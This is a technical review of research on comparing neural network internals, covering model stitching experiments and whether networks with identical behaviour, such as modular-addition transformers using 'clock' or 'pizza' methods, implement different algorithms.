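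### The case for shared representations

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They used AlexNet as the end network and similar classifiers trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of scene photographs) or on both as the front networks. They fitted T with the task loss on ImageNet pictures and measured how often the joined network's top answer was wrong. AlexNet alone was wrong 43% of the time.

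| Joined after convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on Places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a fitted layer, the error was above 99%, as expected if each network orders its channels differently. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first several layers of different networks are "interchangeable, and hence equivalent", and that deeper layers are more specific to the task.

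In another experiment, they fitted linear maps to compensate for flipping the images upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted for the task gave far fewer classification errors than maps fitted to the activations, but reconstructed the activations less closely. Accurate classification therefore did not require accurate reconstruction of the activations.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared task loss matching with direct matching on three convolutional architectures, using pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialisation. With task loss matching, the joined networks came close to the end network's accuracy at most layers of a 20-layer ResNet. Joins after the first layer were the worst, but they still kept 80% of that accuracy. Direct matching did much worse and failed at several layers,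 although it worked fairly well at many others. Wider networks were easier to join.

Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched a network to itself, starting from a T that changed nothing. They then trained T to lower the CKA score between its output and the normal activations while keeping the network's answers correct. The score fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. They presented this as a warning to people who use similarity scores. It is also a warning about stitching, because a joined network can perform well even as its activations move away from the ones it is supposed to reproduce.

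The best-known argument from stitching comes from *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021). The paper contrasts two extreme scenarios: "snowflakes", in which every training run produces incompatible internals, and "Anna Karenina", in which "all successful models end up learning roughly the same internal representations". The second is named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. If the second scenario holds, the early layers of any good network should plug into any other with little drop in performance, and better early layers should improve a weaker network.

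Their experiments supported both predictions:

- Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts could be joined at every layer, with at most about 3% more error. This held for several ResNets, a simple convolutional network and a vision transformer.
- Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, could be joined to an ordinary ImageNet classifier with at most about 5% more error.
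- Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.
- A network that had learned only to tell animals from objects could supply roughly the first half of the layers of a ten-class classifier.

Bansal and colleagues call two networks stitching-connected if they can be joined at all layers with a low penalty, and conjecture that almost any two runs of the same training procedure are. They interpret this as such runs having "essentially equivalent internal representations". They see stitching as having an advantage over CKA. Between one self-supervised network and its supervised counterpart, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can give them zero weight.

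A control with an untrained front network tested whether T could be classifying the images itself. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which shows that T isn't powerful enough to classify images from arbitrary activations. The control leaves open whether T can convert any well-organised representation into a usable form, even if that representation is organised around different information.

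The basic finding that parts of two networks can be joined still holds, but researchers dispute what a successful join means. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large pretrained vision models can be reliably stitched with appropriate training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that stitching works best between similar architectures.

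### Distant layers can be joined too

Bansal and colleagues joined each layer only to the layer at the same depth in the other network. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and joined every block of layers in each network to every block in each of the others. They expected most layers to have one good partner, at a similar depth.

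Accuracy was high whenever the front layer was at the same relative depth as the end layer or deeper, however far apart they were. For example, a layer near the output of one network could feed a layer near the input of another. Joins from early layers into late ones worked less well. With untrained networks, accuracy was low for almost every pair of layers.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or that the stitching layer may have to pass on only the class. Alternatively, T may produce activations that differ from the normal ones but still lead to the right answers, which they call the hacking hypothesis. To test it, they measured how far the output of T was from the end network's normal activations, and compared this distance with that for a T fitted to reproduce those activations. The differences were mostly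 in the predicted direction but too small to settle the matter.

### Finding the same layer again

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) proposed a test that any similarity score should pass: it should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the network. They trained ten eight-block ResNet-18 networks and ten small twelve-block vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, and joined the blocks within each network in every combination.

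Direct matching, CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance picked the right block every time. Task loss matching did so in 63.75% of cases for the ResNets (51 of 80) and 24.17% for the transformers (29 of 120), even though Balogh and Jelasity started the training of T from the direct matching solution. When they joined a block to itself, T initially changed nothing, which was already the right answer, and training moved it away from that answer.

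Many joins reached almost full accuracy, so tiny differences could decide which block ranked first. A wrong pick doesn't mean the score was far off. But if a distant layer can score as high as the layer itself, a high score doesn't show which layers correspond.

A harder test is to find the block at the same depth in a network trained from a different random start:

| Score | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
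|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| CCA (weighted version) | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Task loss matching | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |

The last two rows use the same fitted layer. The distance version measures how closely T reproduces the end network's activations, and the accuracy version measures how well the joined network classifies. Both do better than task loss matching, but on the transformers the accuracy version is barely better than guessing. No score in the table reliably finds corresponding transformer layers. The scores may be weak, or neighbouring transformer layers may be very alike.

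Balogh and Jelasity's explanation for the failures is close to the hacking hypothesis. They trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those caused by unfamiliar kinds of images, then gave the detector the activations that T produced. Under task loss matching, the detector could usually separate T's activations almost perfectly from normal ones, even though the joined networks classified well. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. Under direct matching, whenever a joined network did well, its activations also looked normal.

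This is better evidence than Hernandez and colleagues had, because a detector can pick up a change in the activation pattern that an average distance would miss. It fits the toy example above, where T produced (3, 3) for a network that never produces that pair.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing performance. They also tested it by removing dimensions from a layer and checking whether the score fell as a simple classifier using that layer got worse. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the score and the classifier's performance was 0.92 for the accuracy version of direct matching and 0.72 for CKA. On ImageNet, CCA did slightly better than direct matching.

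They still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not similar, because when it fails, even a method that can use abnormal activations has failed to join them. But a join may also fail because the search for T missed a map that works. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training sometimes got stuck when T started from random values.

### Joining a colour detector to a digit classifier

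Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether networks that use entirely different information can be joined. They took images of handwritten digits and gave each digit its own background colour, for example red for every 0. A network can then classify the images by shape or by colour. They trained one network to use shape, by giving it digits with random background colours, and another to use colour, by giving it colours with random digits.

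They joined the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network, and fitted and tested T on images in which colour and shape agreed. At every layer, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, so by the usual standard the two networks were fully compatible.

Smith and colleagues then removed the digits, because the colour network's early layers may still carry some information about shape, even if the network never uses it. They trained a front network on plain coloured squares, took an end network trained on greyscale digits, and fitted and tested T on the squares alone. A red square counted as correct if the joined network answered "0". The end network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the joined network was 100% accurate on squares at every layer.

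They then replaced the front network with clustered noise. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and treated the copies as a layer's activations. T could join this noise to the digit classifier at full accuracy.

In another experiment, they cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves, but trained T with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. These joins also succeeded, especially at later layers. A network that tells 7 from 8 must represent them differently, yet by the stitching test its representation of a 7 could replace its representation of an 8.

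The results extended to larger networks, though not at every layer. The table shows the accuracy of 50-layer ResNets with clustered noise joined to an ImageNet classifier, and with an ImageNet network (tested on ten classes of pictures) joined to a network that recognises ten kinds of birdsong:

| Joined before | Noise into ImageNet classifier | Pictures into birdsong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
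| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Final classifier | 100% | 88.4% |
| End network alone, on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% |

Smith and colleagues could not successfully join a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, although joining them in the opposite direction worked from the third block on. The success of stitching therefore depends on something about the networks, but not necessarily on whether they share information about the input.

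Most of these experiments depart from the usual procedure. Bansal and colleagues fit and test T on the task that both networks learned, whereas Smith and colleagues often used data that the end network had never seen, to rule out leaked information. The first colour experiment makes the same point without this change. The experiments show that we could not tell from stitching if two ordinary digit classifiers used different information, but not that they do.

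### Why class clusters are enough

Late in training, a classifier's deeper layers tend to gather the images of each class into a cluster. Suppose there are ten classes, and the front network's activations for class k lie close to a centre cₖ. For each class, choose any vector tₖ to which the end network gives the right answer. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix M with

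Mcₖ = tₖ for all ten classes at once.

An image whose activations are cₖ + e, where e is a small deviation, is then mapped to tₖ + Me. If Me is also small, the end network still gives the right answer. Ten random vectors in a layer with hundreds of dimensions almost always meet the condition, which is why noise works as well as a trained network.

Suppose there are two classes and two neurons. Red images produce activations near (1, 0) and green images near (0, 1), while the end network normally receives about (5, 2) for a 0 and (1, 3) for a 1. The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (1, 3) maps typical red activations to those for a 0, and typical green activations to those for a 1. It maps a slightly unusual red image with activations (0.9, 0.1) to (4.6, 2.1), which is close to a typical 0. The mapping works even though one network detects colours and the other detects shapes.

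Kornblith and colleagues pointed out the same freedom in layers with at least as many neurons as inputs. Here each class acts like a single input, so the freedom remains even with millions of images, as long as they form a few tight clusters.

In convolutional networks T has less freedom, because it can mix channels but can't rearrange the positions in an image. It may therefore be unable to produce the normal activations for a class, but any activations that the end network puts in the right class are enough, even if they are abnormal.

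Clustering also explains why Hernandez and colleagues could join late layers to early ones. A late layer has already separated the classes, so T only has to map ten clusters. In the opposite direction, T would have to replace all the layers that the join skips, which an affine map generally can't do. An untrained network has no class clusters, so it fails the control that Bansal and colleagues used. Smith and colleagues tested the explanation by spreading out their clusters of random noise, and the joined network's accuracy fell as the clusters began to overlap.

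The argument is weaker for tasks with very many classes. An affine map on a 512-dimensional layer can send at most 513 class centres to freely chosen targets, so a join between language models that preserved the probabilities of 50,000 tokens would be harder to dismiss on these grounds than a join between ten-class image classifiers. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from such classifiers.

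Huh and colleagues cited successful joins as additional evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis. Smith and colleagues conclude that an easy join does not by itself show that networks have converged. Converged networks would probably be easy to join, but birdsong classifiers and clustered noise are easy to join too.

### Taking account of what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a repair. Two networks that use the same information should also ignore the same information, and ordinary stitching never checks this. Their method changes the images on which T is fitted:

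1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front network's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Fit T on these substitutes, with the end network's own response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

Suppose the front network responds only to colour and the end network only to shape. The substitute for a red picture of a 0 might be a red image with no digit. The front network gives both the same activations, but the end network's response to the substitute has nothing to do with a 0. T therefore learns the wrong mapping for red images, and the joined network fails on ordinary images. If both networks ignore the same details, the end network responds to x′ much as it does to x, and the result hardly changes.

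The targets must come from the end network. If they were the correct labels, fitting on the substitutes would be no different from ordinary stitching, because x and x′ would have the same label and nearly the same front activations. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried three kinds of target: the end network's final outputs, its activations at the cut (direct matching), and its activations at the cut and at all later layers except the last.

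The method was tested by joining each of four front networks to the same CIFAR-10 classifier and measuring how closely the joined network's predictions agreed with the classifier's. The front networks were the classifier itself, a copy trained from another random start, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images in which the colour of one added pixel indicated the class. With ordinary stitching, agreement was high in the deep layers for all four, even for the network that relied on the pixel. With the substitutes, that network's agreement quickly fell to chance. Agreement for the others fell more steeply the more their training differed from the classifier's.

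Ordinary direct matching also gave high agreement for the pixel network in the deep layers, so the remedy Balogh and Jelasity recommend helps identify layers but doesn't reveal that two networks rely on different cues. This makes sense in terms of clusters, because an affine map can often send each class to its normal position in the end network as easily as to an abnormal one.

In a further experiment, the images used to fit T contained class-revealing pixels that neither network had seen in training. All the networks joined by ordinary stitching came to depend on these pixels to some degree, but this dependence was much smaller, and often close to zero, with the substitutes.

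In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity found that ordinary classifiers could be joined to robust ones, which are trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this with ordinary stitching on unaltered images, but found clear differences when they used the new method's substitutes. Two robust networks were more alike than any other pairing. The main results held for other architectures and for a larger set of images, although no kind of target was best in every case.

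A drawback of the method is that the substitutes start as noise and may look nothing like real images, so a low score can mean that two networks differ only on inputs they will never receive. That may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the networks are interchangeable on ordinary data, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether they use the same cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of true similarity for checking the results, and they tested only image classifiers.

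### Joining in both directions

A join in one direction can succeed where its reverse fails. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. Almudévar and Ortega explain such asymmetry in terms of information. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations in two networks, and let Y be the correct answer. The conditional mutual information I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) measures how much Z₂ would add to what Z₁ already reveals about Y. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for the task if

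I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

so that neither contains anything about the answer that the other lacks.

They prove that if the end network makes the best possible use of Z₂ and T can be any function, Z₁ can be stitched into Z₂ without loss exactly when the first of these quantities is zero. A successful join from Z₁ to Z₂ therefore gives no information about the second quantity. For example, a layer that distinguishes a hundred kinds of object can replace one that only distinguishes animals from objects, but the reverse join would have to recover distinctions that the coarser layer has discarded.

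In practice T is limited, so they replace ordinary information with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of maps can extract. To score a pair of layers, they divide the joined network's accuracy by the end network's in each direction and keep the lower ratio. They compared layers from 58 image classifiers in 12,459 pairings. Most joins worked about equally well in both directions, but a substantial number worked much better in one direction than in the other.

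Restricting T can reverse the direction in which joins succeed. With no restriction, joining an early layer to a later one in the same network is trivial, because T can copy the layers in between. With an affine T, that is the difficult direction, as Hernandez and colleagues found. An asymmetry may therefore show only which layer has information in a form that an affine map can use, and it isn't enough on its own to show which layer contains more information.

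Almudévar and Ortega also show that the result depends on how detailed the task is. If two representations are similar for a task, they are similar for any coarser version of it, given mild conditions on the maps. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes fall into twenty groups, and found that joined networks nearly always did at least as well, relative to the end network, at naming the group as at naming the class. Reconstructing the whole input is the most detailed task, so two representations that are similar for it are similar for every task. Similarity for a less detailed task does not guarantee similarity for reconstruction. In their experiments, layers often supported the same answers even though neither could reconstruct the other well.

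Testing both directions guards against mistaking a richer representation for an equivalent one, but it doesn't solve the colour problem. When colour and shape each determine the label completely, neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so both quantities in the definition are zero and the two networks count as functionally similar. Smith and colleagues also joined their shape network to the colour network, and at some layers the joined network again beat the end network alone. On Almudévar and Ortega's account, this result is not an error, because stitching measures shared information about the label, which shouldn't be mistaken for shared information about the input.

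### From joined layers to matched neurons

Even a join that passes all these tests doesn't pair individual neurons. An affine T between two layers of 512 channels has 262,144 weights, and each output channel can mix all 512 channels of the front network. Networks A and B in the earlier example, whose neurons differ by a rotation of 45 degrees, can be joined without error.

Csiszárik and colleagues tried to make the mixtures simpler by penalising non-zero weights in T. Direct matching lost accuracy sharply once 80% to 90% of the weights were zero, while task loss matching lost less. They concluded that the relation between two layers is typically not a one-to-one pairing. A good T is not always unique either. When they fitted T several times from different starting values, a blend of two good solutions usually worked about as well as either one. In the first three layers of one architecture,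 the blend worked less well, so the fits there had found substantially different translations.

We can learn about neurons only by restricting T to the changes that the activation function allows. Godfrey and colleagues, who derived those changes for ReLU, fitted stitching layers that could only reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors. Such a layer can join two networks without any loss if they differ only by these symmetries. They tested these layers on 32 pairs of the small image classifiers from their Procrustes comparison, which were about 91% accurate.

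With an unrestricted affine T, the joined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. When T could only reorder and scale neurons, they lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one layer. The difference between these results confirms that one network's neurons are not simply the other's in a new order. But the restricted T still did surprisingly well, and its flexibility doesn't explain why. Godfrey and colleagues also fitted low-rank affine maps, which pass the activations through a few dimensions. These maps have more adjustable numbers than a reordering with scaling, yet they reduced accuracy significantly more.

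A restricted T assigns a partner to every channel, which an affine T never does. These partners may not be true counterparts, however, because Godfrey and colleagues chose the order by its effect on the task loss. Ito and colleagues found that averaging two networks can work with quite different neuron orders, and the same could be true of stitching. Repeating the search from several starting points and checking whether the chosen partners respond to the same images would show how reliable the pairing is.

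## Can networks with the same behaviour use different algorithms?

Two networks can give the same answers using different algorithms. An algorithm here means the intermediate quantities a network computes and the order in which it uses them. For example, a network could find x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying x − y by x + y. For x = 5 and y = 3, the first method computes 25 and 9, the second computes 2 and 8, and both give 16.

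No reordering, rescaling or other change of coordinates turns the first method's intermediate quantities into the second's. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give the squares (1, 1), but their differences and sums are (0, 2) and (2, 0), and no rule can map (1, 1) to both. So two algorithms for the same function need not be related by any of the usual weight symmetries. The XOR networks described earlier also differed internally, but they agreed on only four inputs. Researchers have studied the question most closely with modular addition.

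### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as tokens and must output the token for their modular sum. With a modulus of 59 there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check a network's answers to all of them.

Behaviour alone can show whether a network has memorised its training sums or learned a rule, because a network that has only memorised them fails on sums held back from training. Small transformers often memorise first and learn a rule much later, which researchers call grokking. But once two networks answer all 3,481 sums correctly, their answers are the same on every possible input.

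Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer had learned. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For 10 + 3 with modulus 12, the steps are:

1. Put 10 at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. Written as (cosine, sine), these points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Apply the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees.
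3. Score each possible answer by the dot product of its own point with this one. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With a modulus of 59, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.994, almost tying with it. The network therefore uses several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers. An answer next to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

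Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this method inside the network. Its weights and activations contained repeating waves, and the matrix that produces the output scores had about ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five circles. When they replaced parts of the network with the formulas above, it performed as well as before, and sometimes better.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

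*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the method above the clock and described a second method, the pizza. The pizza also starts with points on a circle, but it averages them. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.250, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, half the answer's angle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it.

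One simple way to double the angle uses absolute values:

- |0.250| − |0.067| = 0.183
- (|0.250 + 0.067| − |0.250 − 0.067|)/√2 = 0.095

The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27 degrees. The closest number is 1, at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The clock algorithm requires products of the two inputs, which attention can compute.

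Averaging has a weakness. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is the centre, which says nothing about the sum. In the idealised formulas, the pizza's scores equal the clock's multiplied by |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between a and b:

| Sum, modulus 12 | Clock's score for the correct answer | Pizza's score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
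| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

Using several circles compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%.

Two tests distinguish the methods. The first measures how much the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b, on a scale where 0 means the difference fully determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The second test compares how the output responds to small changes in the points for a and b. Averaging treats the two points alike, so the responses should be the same, whereas multiplying makes the response to one point depend on the other. The similarity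 of the responses was 99% for the pizza network and 33% for the clock network.

The test of responses requires access to the network's internal vectors for a and b, but the score test uses only the output. The networks therefore behave the same only if behaviour means the answers they choose, because someone could tell them apart from their full scores.

The pizza network's attention gave both tokens fixed, equal weights, while the clock network learned its attention weights. Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with blends of fixed and learned attention. Among one-layer networks that answered every validation sum correctly and arranged the numbers in circles, those with little learned attention passed the tests for the pizza and those with more passed the tests for the clock. The change from pizza to clock was fairly sharp, and it occurred at a higher level of learned attention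 in wider networks. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers used circles. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

### Is there a clock in the clock network?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the trained networks differ this much. They studied all the neurons that belong to one circle as a group. If a network follows the clock method, the values entering these neurons should trace a circle, because they depend only on a + b. In a pizza network they should fill a disc, because averages lie inside the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found nearly identical discs in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They conclude that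 the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which inputs made each neuron most active. With both fixed and learned attention, these were mostly inputs where a and b were close together. A third design, which placed the vectors for a and b side by side instead of adding them, was clearly different. Its neurons represented the two angles separately, so their values formed the surface of a doughnut. The group still regards this as a variant of the same computation, because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc.

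Networks with fixed and learned attention differ in some ways, even if they are "nearly identical". The test of responses gave overlapping results for the two types, but the distributions were far apart. A few neurons in the learned-attention networks also responded directly to a + b, as the clock requires. So the type of attention affects the calculation, but the evidence now suggests a difference of degree more than a switch between two algorithms.

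### One strategy at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that even the ideal clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 40 and 61 modulo 91 = 7 × 13, one can add them modulo 7, which gives 3, and modulo 13, which gives 10. Each result narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets is the answer, 10.

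A prime modulus has no such factors, but waves can group numbers in nearly the same way. With modulus 66, a cosine wave with 11 cycles has the same value, 1, at 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, which is prime, its values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.98. A neuron that follows this wave therefore picks out an approximate coset, a set of numbers to which it responds almost equally. Neurons that follow other waves pick out other sets, and the correct answer is the number that fits all of them.

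McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and simpler feedforward networks with one to four layers. In many settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The number of different waves grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With modulus 66, the networks more often learned waves that give exact cosets.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Earlier papers used it for what one group of neurons does with one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. Whether two networks share an algorithm then depends on how much the description includes:

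| What the description includes | Ideal clock and ideal pizza | Two ideal pizzas with different circles |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | same | same |
| The strategy of narrowing down the sum with several waves | same | same |
| The strategy, and how each circle combines a and b | different | same |
| All of this, and which circles the network uses | different | different |

The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. Knowing the general strategy is enough to predict that a network needs several waves. But predicting which sums will fail when most of the circles are removed requires knowing how each circle combines a and b, because only the pizza algorithm fails at particular differences between a and b. A coarse description can also be too broad to exclude much. The theorem about approximate cosets holds for any neuron that follows a wave, so the evidence for the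 claim is the finding that trained neurons do follow waves. A network that stored all the sums in a table would not fit the description.

Two networks can also appear to use different algorithms because a researcher describes them in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network's modular multiplication becomes addition, which a few waves can describe, when the numbers are relabelled by exponents. With modulus 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication had seemed to need a different and messier method than addition, with waves of every frequency, because researchers arranged the numbers in their usual order.

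### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers disagreed about how the same kind of network computes group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the reordering that matches the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued instead that the network works by elimination. A neuron checks whether the combined reordering belongs to a certain set, such as those that move the second object to fourth place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of the reorderings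 outside the set.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found the weight patterns behind both explanations in every network they examined. Both explanations were incomplete, because the matrix explanation didn't show how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication, and the elimination explanation allowed many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices shuffle a fixed set of vectors. For five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Weights of this form produce both earlier patterns.

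They tested the explanations by turning them into programs that read a network's weights and prove a minimum accuracy. A good explanation should make this faster than trying every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. The elimination explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although this may be partly because the programs make cautious assumptions. Many of the networks that their own explanation failed to cover differed from it in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs. The hundred networks may therefore not all use the same algorithm at this level of detail.

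Interventions on the activations had not settled the dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the elimination method, and got qualitatively the same results.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour at every pixel. Each hidden neuron also produces a picture, which shows how active the neuron is at each position.

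One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked over many generations, and it draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' outputs look identical, but their hidden neurons produce different pictures. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, hidden neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output.

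Changing one weight at a time also affected the two networks' pictures differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, and most changes left the skull recognisable. Changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning and usually broke its symmetry.

As a smaller example, the functions 2|x| and 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) are equal for every x, but the first uses one weight for both positive and negative x, while the second stores that weight twice. Changing the weight in the first function to 3 gives 3|x|, which is still symmetric. Changing only the ReLU(x) weight in the second function to 3 gives 3 at x = 1 but 2 at x = −1.

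Perturbing a network's weights therefore shows which other functions are close to its current one, which observing its behaviour can't show, even on every input. This matters for further training because training changes the weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares how well the two kinds of network keep old abilities while learning new ones and, judging by its title, finds that those organised like the bred network do better.

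Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look just as orderly as the bred one in other coordinates. They tried the directions in which its activations vary most, and also changed many weights at once along random directions, but the disorder remained. Their evidence is still narrow. They analysed only three pictures in depth, judged order largely by eye, and chose which weight changes to display, though they published the rest. The two networks also differed in much more than the training algorithm, since the bred one grew gradually, producing many other pictures along the way.

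### Larger models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models also store one skill in several separate pieces. They cite GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. Such errors are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because a single mechanism could produce them if it received worse inputs in one case. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, which Feucht and colleagues found by looking inside Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the model uses a single mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Correct answers about months would not by themselves show whether the model used this mechanism or a separate one for addition modulo 12.

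He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed two networks that behave identically but work differently. One has four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain without feedback. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of trials can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials.

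They then compared trained networks by counting how many parts carry the information needed for a task. They replaced the activations of a few parts with those from another input, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly at least 90% of the time. Thirty small networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones were all 100% accurate, but ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

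The same method found that language models doing the same task can need different numbers of attention heads. To work out which of two people receives something, the original GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of five models with the same architecture needed two. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of those five needed two heads and others three, although they differed only in their random seed. Three larger models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

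These counts show that equally accurate models can divide a task differently among their parts. They are weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms, because two heads in one model may split a computation that a single head performs in another, just as two duplicate neurons can replace one. The count also depends on the threshold, and in one language model it rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training.

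## Can interventions show that two networks share an algorithm?

He and colleagues replaced activations to count the parts of a network that carry particular information. The same technique can test a hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer. A researcher writes down an algorithm, changes one of its intermediate values, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network then give the same output. If two networks pass this test for the same algorithm, they may share it. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how freely the researcher can choose which change inside the network counts as the corresponding one.

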